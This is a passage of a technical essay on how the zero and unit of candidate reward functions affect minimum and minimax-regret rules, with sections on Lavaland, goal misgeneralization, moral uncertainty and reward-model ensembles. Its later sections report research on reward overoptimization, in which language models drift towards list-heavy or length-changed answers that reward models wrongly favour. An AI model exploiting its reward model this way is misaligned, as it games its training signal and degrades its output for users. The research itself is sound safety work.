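where ξ runs over all possible routes and r_i(ξ) is a route's total reward under function i. This compares a route with the alternatives, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it loosely as controlling for how much reward is available.

The training average performed best in a comparison they made before the main experiment. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually still find a route like those it would have taken in training. They expect the right reference to vary with the situation. Lavaland suits this one unusually well, since 95% of a test map is familiar terrain. If no familiar route existed, the robot would choose the route with the smallest worst-case shortfall from its training behaviour, and the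 reference would no longer be a safe default.

Using the initial state as the reference point has a different weakness. If the robot in the table starts on lava, lava gets the value 0. Moving to dirt could be 2.1 better or 1.9 worse, and the possible loss is enough to keep the robot on the lava.

### Worst case for each step or for the whole route

The robot can look for the worst reward function once for the whole route or separately at every step. The two versions of the score are

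min_i Σ_t r_i(s_t)  and  Σ_t min_i r_i(s_t),

where s_t is the state at step t. The per-step score can never be higher, because it lets a different function supply the lowest value at each step. Suppose a route crosses two strange cells. One function gives them 1 and −1, and the other gives them −1 and 1. The route's total is 0 under both functions, but its per-step score is −2. Compared with a plain route worth −0.5 at each of two steps, it wins under the whole-route version and loses under the per-step version.

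If one of the functions is correct throughout, no candidate supports a total of −2. Yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step version substantially more robust, and this choice mattered more than the choice of reference. They suspect this is because the number of sampled functions was limited. For a whole route, a single sample has to be pessimistic about every new kind of terrain. Suppose a route crosses five new kinds, and each sample has an even chance of being pessimistic about each kind. With 20 samples, the chance that at least one is pessimistic about all five is only 47%. The per-step version needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind, which is almost certain.

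In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) builds on this robot and also plans step by step. His planner uses either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Both depend on where each sampled reward function's zero is set.

Per-step planning also gives *reward shaping* a new effect. To speed up learning, designers sometimes assign each state s a potential Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. When we add up the discounted rewards along a route, the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the final state has potential 0, shaping changes the total by −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from that start. When the minimum is taken over whole routes, shaping one candidate's rewards therefore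 only adds an offset to its utility.

With a per-step minimum, shaping one candidate's rewards can change which route the agent chooses. Suppose two candidates both give 1 for each step of a two-step route and 0.75 for each step of another, with no discounting. Adding the lowest reward at each step gives the routes scores of 2 and 1.5, so the agent chooses the first. Shaping one candidate by giving the halfway state on the first route a potential of 1 changes that candidate's rewards on the route to 2 and 0. Every route's total stays the same under both candidates, but the lowest rewards at the first route's two steps are now 1 and 0. Its score falls to 1, and the agent switches to the other route.

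A per-step offset can even change a single candidate's preferences if routes differ in length. With a reward of 1 per step, a five-step route beats a three-step route 5 to 3. Subtracting 2 from each step's reward changes the totals to −5 and −3, so the shorter route now wins.

Economists and machine-learning researchers use an *anchor* to set a zero for every state. Rewards inferred from demonstrations can vary from state to state without changing the behaviour they explain. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the average one-step reward that an anchor policy gets in each state. A common special case gives one action a reward of 0 in every state. If every candidate gave that action 0, an agent that took the minimum across candidates at each step could always score 0 by repeating it. The agent would do something else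 only if a plan's worst-case rewards added up to more than 0. As with any reference, the choice of anchor would partly determine what the agent does.

### Regret puts the zero at each candidate's best option

The reference point can be a different option for each candidate. Regret measures each candidate from its own best option, which is A for u1 and C for u2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under u1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
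| Regret under u2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 5 | 4 | 8 |

B has the smallest worst regret, so the *minimax regret* rule picks it. As before, this is the minimum rule with each candidate's best value set to 0, so offsets no longer matter. No option has zero regret under both candidates, so none wins automatically. If the candidates agreed on the best option, it would have zero regret under both and win. A candidate that is indifferent between all options gives each one zero regret, so it can't make them all tie, as it could under a plain minimum.

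The zero depends on which options exist, since a new best option moves it. Rescaling a candidate can also still change the choice. If we multiply u2 by a factor, A wins when the factor is below 0.8, B when it is between 0.8 and 4, and C when it is above 4. Enlarging u2 therefore moves the choice towards the option that u2 ranks highest, as it does under a sum.

The log-constant offset from Lavaland is a smooth form of regret. With n options, c_i becomes log Σ exp(u_i(x)), which lies between the candidate's best value and that value plus log n. In the running example, the constants are 10.02 and 6.13, close to the best values of 10 and 6. Subtracting them gives A, B and C scores of −5.13, −4.02 and −8.02, which are close to the negatives of their worst regrets.

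How closely this offset matches regret depends on the unit of utility. When a candidate's values are close together, the constant is approximately their mean plus log n, so the offset puts the zero near the mean instead of at the best option. In the earlier example with options P, Q, R and S, range normalization selected P with the zero at the best option and Q with the zero at the mean. The log-constant offset selects Q if each candidate's values run from 0 to 1, and P if the same values are rescaled to run from 0 to 10. A designer who uses this offset therefore has to choose a unit, and the candidates' preferences don't determine which one.

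The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 but, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), didn't endorse it. That paper applies the rule to an agent whose reward function is known only to lie in some set. The agent chooses a policy as if an adversary will then choose the reward function under which that policy falls furthest short of the optimal one. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the set as containing every utility function that fits what a user has revealed, such as upper and lower bounds on the utility of various outcomes. Such bounds also put the functions on a common scale, which rival moral theories may lack. Computing the minimax-regret choice is often infeasible because there can be too many decisions and utility functions.

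### How minimax regret differs from a plain minimum

The two rules can disagree even if everyone accepts the same zero and unit. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) compares them for a planner choosing between two medical treatments when the evidence gives only a range for how well each works. Suppose the old treatment cures 40% to 50% of patients and the new one 35% to 80%, and any combination within these ranges is possible.

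The minimum rule chooses the old treatment, because its minimum of 40% is higher than the new treatment's 35%. The worst regret from choosing the old treatment is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points, and from choosing the new one it is 50 − 35 = 15. Minimax regret therefore chooses the new treatment. With two treatments, minimax regret chooses the one whose range has the higher midpoint.

If the planner can divide the patients, the minimum rule still gives everyone the old treatment. Minimax regret gives the new treatment to 40/(40 + 15), or 73%, of the patients, which lowers the worst regret to 10.9 points. Manski argues for dividing patients because it limits the damage whichever treatment turns out to be worse. An agent that could randomize in the running example would choose A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, for an expected regret of about 2.9 under both candidates. But the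 agent would still end up with a single option, whereas the planner gives each treatment to some of the patients.

Manski's planner is unsure about facts, and a cure counts the same whichever facts are true. The minimum rule therefore has a clear meaning, and regret leaves out the overall level of the cure rates, which could matter. If a more dangerous strain of the disease would lower both cure rates by 20 points, the minimum rule uses the rates for that strain, while the regret from choosing the wrong treatment is unchanged. An agent unsure of its utility function may have no shared zero across candidates. One candidate may then assign every option a very low utility only because of an arbitrary offset, and regret has the advantage of ignoring it. If the candidates do have comparable levels, as on the universal-scale view, regret discards information about which candidate describes the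 worse situation.

### Minimax regret in training

In the coin game, an agent can learn the wrong goal because two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what happens when the goals lead to different behaviour on a few training levels. In one of their games, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, but the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner is almost as good as going to the cheese.

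They first prove that training on average reward can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 1, training can stop at any policy within ε of the highest average, and at most a share ε of levels distinguish the goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average is within ε of the best and training may stop there. Minimax regret rules this out. A policy can respond to the level it is in, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, however common that level is after training.

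Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three maze games: the corner game, one with a dish that usually holds the cheese, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary levels of the key game have 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

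The standard method draws levels at random from the training mix and maximizes average reward. It learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, and in the dish game unless at least about 1% did. The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to fall far short of the best possible reward, and train on those more often. In the corner game, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The most flexible one also makes altered copies of stored levels. When given exact values for the best possible reward, it performed well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

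Without exact values, the same method did worse than random sampling in the key game. It estimated the best possible reward on each level from the highest reward the agent had obtained there. With few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimates were too low and the distinguishing levels seemed to involve little regret. An agent that measures its candidate utility functions by regret faces the same difficulty, because it has to know how well it could do under each one.

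Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced regret with low reward, which turns the objective into a plain minimum. In the corner game, mazes in which the mouse can't reach the cheese filled about 80% of the store in most runs, though they make up about 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained this way performed badly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze is like an indifferent candidate with a low constant value, since every policy scores 0 there. Its regret is also 0, so a method that selects for high regret doesn't pick it.

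The experiment supports using regret instead of a plain minimum when some cases are hopeless whatever the agent does. But the adversary varies the level while the goal and reward function stay fixed, so the experiment doesn't test an agent with several candidate reward functions. Because all levels share one reward function, regrets on different levels also have the same unit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward is correct even on the rare levels.

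### What each reference makes the agent do

Suppose an agent can wait, follow a modest plan, or follow a bold plan. Waiting is worth 0 under both candidates, the modest plan is worth 2 under the first and 1 under the second, and the bold plan is worth 10 under the first and −4 under the second. The last three scores in each row show the lower of each option's two values after the subtraction.

| Reference | Wait | Modest plan | Bold plan | Minimum rule |
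|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 1 | −4 | modest |
| Training behaviour, if it was the bold plan | −10 | −8 | 0 | bold |
| Best option under each candidate | −10 | −8 | −5 | bold |

With inaction as the reference, the agent acts only when every candidate assigns the action higher utility than inaction. This suits an agent that can safely stop and ask somebody. It suits a self-driving car on a motorway much less well, because stopping there is dangerous, and one candidate that wrongly rates stopping highest can prevent any other choice. The agent also becomes more passive as the number of candidates grows. If each of 50 sampled reward functions independently has a 95% chance of rating an action above inaction, all 50 do so only about 8% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

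The status quo can differ from inaction. A plant that needs water will die if the agent does nothing, so preserving the status quo requires watering it. An agent that measures from the status quo will therefore sometimes intervene to preserve it. If no option can preserve it, the agent picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss from it. Measuring from the status quo also preserves whatever is wrong with the present, as it did for the robot that started on lava.

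Training behaviour is a better default if people have checked it and the new situation is similar. But it keeps the agent's old mistakes unless every candidate recognizes them as mistakes. In the table, an agent that followed the bold plan in training continues with it, although the second candidate ranks it below waiting. (Methods that learn from people's preferences often measure reward from a reference answer for similar reasons.)

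If the reference follows the agent's recent behaviour, it can move during training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a language model to follow any stated mix of objectives, such as harmlessness and humour. An adversary steers the training towards mixes the model handles badly. The adversary rates each response on each objective by comparing it with the others in the same batch. When the rewards in a batch are close together, this amounts to subtracting each objective's batch average. That average changes with the sampled mixes, so Lee and colleagues don't claim that the adversary minimizes a fixed objective. The model still trains on the original rewards.

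A moving reference is riskier under a soft-minimum, because small losses can add up. With two equally likely candidates and β = 0.05, a change that gains 4 under one and loses 3 under the other scores slightly above the reference, but two such changes together score below the original reference. But if the agent resets the reference after each change, it will accept the same trade repeatedly, and the second candidate's losses will grow without limit. This can't happen under the minimum rule, because every move away from an available reference must be an improvement under every candidate.

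Measuring from the best achievable value gives the agent no default to fall back on. In the table, the agent chooses the bold plan under regret because a shortfall of 8 under the first candidate outweighs a shortfall of 5 under the second. Someone who wants a cautious agent may object that the second candidate ranks the bold plan below doing nothing, while the modest plan is better than doing nothing under both. Regret counts missed gains and actual losses equally, so it can favor bolder plans than its worst-case form suggests.

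This choice also depends on the unit, since using regret selects the modest plan instead if we multiply the second candidate by anything above 1.6. With waiting as the reference, the modest plan wins at every scale because it is the only plan that both candidates prefer to waiting. A shared default can settle a disagreement without a common unit, but only by giving each candidate a veto. Using regret removes the veto, so we have to weigh one candidate's shortfall against another's. A reference point fixes only the offsets. To fix the units as well, we would need a second outcome that every candidate values equally.

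## Can outcomes on which the candidates agree fix the scale?

Suppose every candidate ranks an outcome s above an outcome r. We can give r the value 0 and s the value 1 under each candidate by replacing u_i(x) with

(u_i(x) − u_i(r)) / (u_i(s) − u_i(r)).

We can call these two outcomes *anchors*. The subtraction fixes the candidate's offset and the division fixes its scale, so neither remains free. Giving the anchors utilities of 20 and 50 instead would change all the candidates in the same way, so the minimum rule would still make the same choice. Range normalization uses a similar formula, but its two fixed points can be different outcomes for different candidates.

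### Candidates that match on familiar cases

The two Lavaland reward functions gave the same rewards to the target, dirt and grass, but one gave lava 2 and the other gave it −2. If we anchor dirt at 0 and the target at 1, grass gets −0.33 under both functions, while lava gets 2.11 under one and −2.33 under the other, so the robot avoids lava. Anchoring any other pair of familiar terrains gives the same ranking, because the functions match on all three. Setting lava to 0 under both functions, which earlier sent the robot into the lava, would make them disagree about dirt.

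Candidates assign the same utilities to familiar outcomes if they start as copies of one learned reward and differ only in how they extend it to new situations. Shifting or rescaling just one candidate would break this agreement, so there is no ambiguity in their relative zero points and scales.

The situation is different when candidates agree only on how to rank the familiar outcomes. Suppose F, G and H are familiar outcomes, and X and Y are new options.

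| | F | G | H | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Candidate 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The next table rescales candidate 2 so that it matches candidate 1 on two of the three familiar outcomes.

| Anchors | Candidate 2's values for X and Y | Score of X | Score of Y | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 2, 6 | 2 | 1.8 | X |
| F and H | 1, 3 | 1 | 1.8 | Y |
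| G and H | 1.33, 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.8 | Y |

The choice depends on the anchors because G lies halfway from F to H under candidate 1 but only a quarter of the way under candidate 2. A designer could detect this by comparing how the candidates rank lotteries. Candidate 1 ranks G for certain above a lottery with a 40% chance of H and a 60% chance of F, while candidate 2 ranks the lottery higher. If the candidates agreed about every lottery over familiar outcomes, matching their utilities on two of those outcomes would match them on all the others. Data that show only which outcome is better can't establish that the candidates agree about lotteries.

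### Anchors that are close together

Measurement error matters more when the anchors have similar values. Suppose we use F and G as anchors and measure candidate 2's value for G as 1.2 instead of 1. X's score falls from 2 to 1.67, and the minimum rule switches to Y. If we use F and H as anchors, the same error of 0.2 in the value of H lowers X's score only from 1 to 0.95, and the choice stays the same.

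If the true gap between the anchors is g and we measure it as g + e, normalizing multiplies every distance from the lower anchor by g/(g + e). For example, if a thermometer maker marks 0 and 1 degrees Celsius on the glass, places the upper mark a tenth of a degree too high, and extends the scale from those two marks, the thermometer will show boiling water at about 91 degrees. If the errors in the two anchors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation equal to the true gap, the measured gap has the wrong sign about 24% of the time, and the formula then reverses the candidate's preferences.

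Using more than two anchors averages out random errors. The least-squares fit of candidate 2 to candidate 1 over F, G and H gives X a score of 1.15, so Y wins. But the misfit in this example is a real disagreement about how good G is, and more data wouldn't remove it. The fit also depends on which familiar cases we include. If we added enough cases like F and G, it would approach the top row of the table, and X would win.

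### Common ground between moral theories

Philosophers have proposed anchors for moral theories too. MacAskill and colleagues call these proposals *common ground accounts*, because they compare theories through parts the theories share. Jacob Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories, and using that difference as the unit. Andrew Sepielli proposed a test for such agreement in 2009. If two theories agree on the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C, he takes each gap to be the same size in both theories.

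MacAskill and colleagues show that this test contradicts itself. Annie and Betty are 16, and each will live nine more years if we save her. A utilitarian counts years of life. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, adds up the square roots of people's lifespans. Both think that saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so Sepielli's test says that they agree on the size of this gain. It is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, which makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5. (MacAskill and colleagues round the gain to 0.5 and get 18.)

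The conflict can change a decision. Suppose a doctor can give a 16-year-old nine more years of life or a 64-year-old twelve more, and saving neither is worth 0 on both theories. Each cell below gives the utilitarian value followed by the rescaled prioritarian value, and the sum uses equal credences.

| Age used to match the theories | Save the 16-year-old | Save the 64-year-old | Minimum rule | Sum |
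|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9, 9 | 12, 6.5 | 16-year-old | 64-year-old |
| 64 | 9, 16.5 | 12, 11.9 | 64-year-old | 16-year-old |

This failure is harder to notice than the one with F, G and H. Within each age group, the theories agree about every lottery over saving both, one or neither. They disagree only about lotteries that mix the age groups. Sepielli gave up the proposal because of this objection.

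He also suggested defining the unit by paradigm cases, such as the moral difference between listening to music and killing for fun, much as a metal cylinder in France once defined the kilogram. MacAskill and colleagues reply that moral theories disagree too much for this to work. An egoist and a utilitarian, for example, would disagree greatly about the size of that difference.

### Agreeing for the same reason

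Tarsney answers the objection by anchoring on what theories value instead of on matching ratios. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is. Her pluralist theory contains an exchange rate between the two, so we can measure beauty in units of pleasure. If an option provides h units of pleasure and b units of beauty, and her credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, its expected value is

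h + (1 − p)b.

Clara has no doubts about what pleasure is worth, but the square-root prioritarian and the utilitarian disagree about what a year of life is worth, so they share nothing in this sense.

The pleasure that both theories count fixes their relative scale but not the offset between them. Suppose a town can build a swimming pool worth 5 units of pleasure and no beauty, or a garden worth 4 units of pleasure and 3 of beauty. The pool scores 5 on both theories, while the garden scores 4 on the theory that counts only pleasure and 7 on the one that also counts beauty, so the minimum rule chooses the pool. If we instead measure beauty from the level the garden would provide, the pool scores 5 and 2 and the garden scores 4 on both, so the rule chooses the garden. Clara's expected-value formula favours the garden whenever p is below two-thirds, wherever we set the zero for beauty. To use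 a minimum, she also needs a complete outcome that both theories place at the same level, perhaps a world with neither pleasure nor beauty.

Tarsney extends the method to theories with no values in common. A theory that values only pleasure and one that values only knowledge become comparable if the agent has some credence in a third theory that values both. But such links can conflict. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with three theories. One trades pleasure for knowledge at 1:1, another trades knowledge for beauty at 1:1, and the third counts one unit of beauty as worth two of pleasure. Together, these rates imply that one unit of pleasure is worth two.

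Tarsney's full account avoids the contradiction by treating the value of pleasure as constant only when other things are equal. On this account, an agent whose theories have conflicting exchange rates must have a belief that explains why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes what the sceptic denies, since the sceptic holds that an agent needn't have any beliefs about how theories compare. Tarsney's requirement does seem to presuppose too much to answer the sceptic. It is still useful to an agent who accepts that pleasure has a constant value, because a conflict then means that at least one exchange rate needs an explanation.

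Sometimes it isn't clear which part two theories share. Tarsney imagines Simone, who is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. That theory could give the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does, or the well off less, and its rationale may settle which. The badly off count for more if deprivation is an additional evil, and the well off count for less if people who have enough can demand less of others. Without a rationale, Tarsney suggests at least a *rough comparability*, in which the theory gives the badly off between one and two times the weight that utilitarianism gives them.

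Rough comparability helps a weighted sum more than it helps a minimum. Suppose Simone can give 10 units of benefit to somebody badly off or a larger benefit, w, to somebody well off, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both theories. The theories conflict if w is between 10 and 20. With equal credences, the sum gives a definite answer in this range except when w is between about 13.3 and 15. The minimum rule gives no definite answer anywhere in the range. If r is the weight on the badly off, helping the badly off person scores 10 under the minimum rule and helping the other scores wr/2. The choice therefore changes at r = 20/w, which is between 1 and 2 whenever the theories conflict.

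### Money as a common unit

Almost everyone has some use for money, so a dollar might serve as a shared good. In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed giving $1 the same value on every theory. He thought this would lead to saner behaviour than range normalization, which can let remote possibilities determine what an agent does now. Because dollars may have little value on some theories, he suggested using a small share of everything the agent owns as the unit instead. He was less worried about giving a lot of weight to a theory on which the agent's resources can achieve nothing of value, because that theory probably wouldn't call for using them.

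Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the post, replied that the value of one more dollar reflects only a utility function's local properties, so very similar functions could get very different weights. Suppose one candidate values wealth of x dollars at x and another values it at 10√x. They agree at $0 and at $100. An extra dollar is worth about five times as much to the square-root candidate when wealth is near $1, the same near $25, and half as much near $100, so the relative scale changes tenfold over that range. A dollar is also a very small gap between anchors, so errors in measuring its value can grow large elsewhere. A comment on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* points out that people who express value in dollars usually tacitly assume that utility is roughly linear over the range in question.

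Christiano answered that most decisions concern local changes, and that diminishing returns connect local values to global ones, especially if the agent can gamble. But he later found a sign error in his reasoning. He had assumed that a theory loses weight as it becomes better off, when it actually gains weight. As a theory receives more money, an extra dollar matters less to it, so the theory must be scaled up to make that dollar worth as much as any other theory's.

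Christiano's example was a theory whose utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it. Suppose two such theories share $100, with credences of 60% and 40%. If a theory receives x dollars, another dollar is worth about 1/x to it, so equalizing the value of a dollar means multiplying its utility by x. Maximizing the weighted sum then divides the money in proportion to credence times current spending. If we start from $50 each and repeat this process, the split becomes 60:40, then 69:31, then 77:23. After ten rounds, the less credible theory gets under $2.

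With equal credences, any split would persist, however lopsided. Setting the unit only once, at the starting point, would also stop the drift and keep the agent at 60:40. Under the minimum rule, an agent that resets the zero to the current split each time would never move money between the theories, because any transfer would lower one theory's utility.

Christiano concluded that equal value per dollar still seemed sensible for value learning, in which a system tries to infer what somebody wants, but not for moral uncertainty. One possible reason is that guesses about one person's values concern a single set of trade-offs, and we can observe how that person spends money. Rival moral theories don't describe one person's values, so there is no equivalent spending to observe.

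### Human welfare as a common unit

Human welfare is another possible anchor, particularly for comparisons between species. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for it on the grounds that we understand the value of welfare through our own experiences, which we value directly. It also notes that fixing the value of human welfare tends to give animals higher priority in expected-value calculations than fixing the value of animal welfare does.

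Suppose we think a chicken is equally likely to matter as much as a human or a hundredth as much. If we fix the value of a human at 1, a chicken is worth 0.505 on average, so saving ten chickens is better than saving one human. If we instead fix the value of a chicken at 1, a human is worth 50.5 on average, so saving the human is better.

The minimum rule reverses both results. With the human fixed at 1, ten chickens are worth 10 or 0.1, so their minimum is 0.1 and the human scores higher. With the chicken fixed at 1, the human is worth 1 or 100, so the human's minimum is 1 and the ten chickens score higher with 10. An anchor that favours animals under expected value can therefore favour humans under a minimum. The argument from experience gives us a reason to choose the human anchor, though members of another species could use the same argument to choose their own species as the anchor.

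### Carrying the unit into unfamiliar cases

In the coin game, both candidate goals are guesses at what the designers were rewarding, so finishing a training level earns 1 under both. It seems reasonable to keep this unit in the unfamiliar case where the coin moves to the middle of the level.

Moral theories may agree for different reasons. Tarsney gives a version of Clara's case in which she accepts the pleasure-only theory only if moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, and the pluralist theory only if morality depends on what people happen to care about. Pleasure has value under both theories, but she has no obvious reason to think it has the same value under each.

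Even when one person changes her mind, there can be two possible anchors for comparing her old and new views. MacAskill and colleagues describe Ursula, who believes that wrong acts are ten times as bad as wrong omissions and then comes to see them as equally bad. She might conclude that omissions are worse than she thought, or that acts are less bad. Suppose she is unsure which view is right and must either kill one person or let five die. On the old view, killing the one is worth −10 and letting the five die is worth −5. If acts are as bad on the new view as on the old, the new values are −10 and −50, and the minimum rule requires her to kill the one. If omissions are as bad on the new view as on the old, the new values are −1 and −5, and the rule requires her to let the five die.

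A well-justified unit can still give one theory enormous stakes outside the familiar cases. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism with a theory that counts only people who already exist. The natural anchor is the welfare of the 7 billion people alive in their example, but the expected number of future people is at least 10 trillion. Suppose we can give one unit of welfare either to everyone alive or to each of those future people. A weighted sum favours the future people at any credence in total utilitarianism above about 0.07%. The minimum rule favours the living, because the other theory assigns 0 to the benefit to future people. But if we count the unit as already belonging to the future people, so that they lose it when we help the living, the minimum rule favours them at any credence in total utilitarianism above zero.

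For learned rewards, the danger is that a candidate extrapolates badly. Suppose twenty candidates agree on familiar outcomes, with values between 0 and 1. Nineteen of them assign a new option 0.9, and one assigns it −1,000. Range normalization would make this −1,000 no worse than another candidate's drop from 1 to 0, whereas shared anchors preserve its size. We can't tell from data on the familiar outcomes whether the −1,000 is justified or a mistake.

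## How do systems that take the minimum of learned reward models handle this?

Engineers often train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same data so that a mistake by one of them does less damage. Each model is an estimate of what the same people want, so scoring an answer by its lowest reward applies the minimum rule with the reward models as the candidates. Their offsets and scales depend on how the models are trained on people's comparisons.

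### What comparisons fix and what they leave free

The usual way to train a reward model on people's choices between two answers relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns scores into probabilities. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that somebody prefers y to another answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

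A lead of 0 gives a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The subtraction cancels any constant C(x) added to the scores of all answers to prompt x, so the data leave one free constant for each prompt.

The labels do fix the scale. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, which would worsen the fit if 73% was right. The unit comes from the noise in people's judgements, so noisier judges produce smaller gaps between scores. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, gaps of 1, 2 and 4 shrink to 0.47, 0.80 and 1.05, and no gap can exceed log 3, or about 1.10.

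Reward models trained on the same choices have roughly the same unit because the noise in those choices is the same. That unit may still be a poor one for a cautious agent. People might agree almost unanimously that an answer with a spelling mistake is worse, but split evenly over which of two answers gives safer medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would then assign a large reward gap to the spelling mistake and none to the difference in medical advice.

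### When the constant changes a minimum

Suppose two models score a short and a long answer to each of two prompts.

| | Model 1: short, long | Model 2: short, long |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Second prompt | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 |

The next table adds a constant to model 2 and gives the lowest score of the short answer, then of the long one.

| Constant added to model 2 | First prompt | Second prompt |
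|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, −1: short | 1, −1: short |
| 0 | 0.5, −1: short | −0.5, −1: short |
| −3 | −2.5, −3.5: short | −3.5, −2.5: long |

Both models score the short answer higher on the first prompt, so no constant can change the choice. They rank the answers to the second prompt differently, and the minimum switches to the long answer once the constant falls below −0.5. If the constants vary between prompts, the minimum will follow one model on some prompts and the other model on others, for reasons unrelated to the answers. An average of the two models would make the same choice whatever the constants.

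Such disagreements are common. In *Helping or Herding?*, two reward models pretrained with different random seeds usually scored different answers highest among the same 16.

### Fixing the constant during training

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote that paper, remove the freedom with a small penalty. For each training pair, it is

η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the other answer, and η is 0.01. The penalty is smallest when the two scores sum to 0. Even a tiny η is enough to settle the constant, because nothing in the fit pulls against it.

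In effect, the midpoint of each compared pair is a shared reference point worth 0 under every model, because the models train on the same pairs. No penalty applies to a new prompt, so the zeros stay aligned there only if the networks all generalize from their training prompts in the same way.

Suppose each model's scores for a short answer and a long answer sum to 0. Let g be the largest lead that any model gives the short answer, and h the largest lead that any model gives the long one. If the models disagree, the short answer's minimum score is −h/2 and the long one's is −g/2, so the minimum picks the short answer when g is larger than h. Minimax regret makes the same choice. With two models, so does the average, but with five models the average can differ. If four models score the long answer higher by 1 and the fifth scores the short answer higher by 2, the minimum picks the short answer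 and the average picks the long one.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. They built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

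The next table shows how often the answer with the highest ensemble score beat an answer from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. These ensembles contain the largest models and differ in pretraining.

| How the ensemble combines scores | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
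| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The minimum beat a single model but came last among the ensemble methods, although the differences were small. It did slightly better than the mean with the smallest models on the Reddit task. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensemble's mistakes. All the ensembles trained on preferences used the penalty, so we can't tell from these results how much damage free constants would have done.

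Eisenstein and colleagues found failures that ensembles using the mean didn't prevent. After training against such an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The members had learned similar errors, so they all scored these changes as improvements. Taking the minimum can't correct this kind of mistake, however the candidates are normalized, because shifting and stretching them can't reverse a ranking they all share.

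### A minimum without a correction

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) judged the minimum more favourably in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They studied *overoptimization*, in which a language model's answers keep scoring higher on its reward model while getting worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to learn. To measure it, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

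Each ensemble had five members. When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30% over a single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum showed no overoptimization in either case, but taking the mean did with noisy labels. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model and noisy labels, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

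The paper describes no step that aligns the members' constants or scales. The members shared a pretrained network, training data and settings, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data, which may have kept their constants close together. The results also suggest that the constants were close. If they had differed by much more than the scores of rival answers did, the member with the lowest constant would have determined the minimum on each prompt, and the minimum would have performed about as well as a single model.

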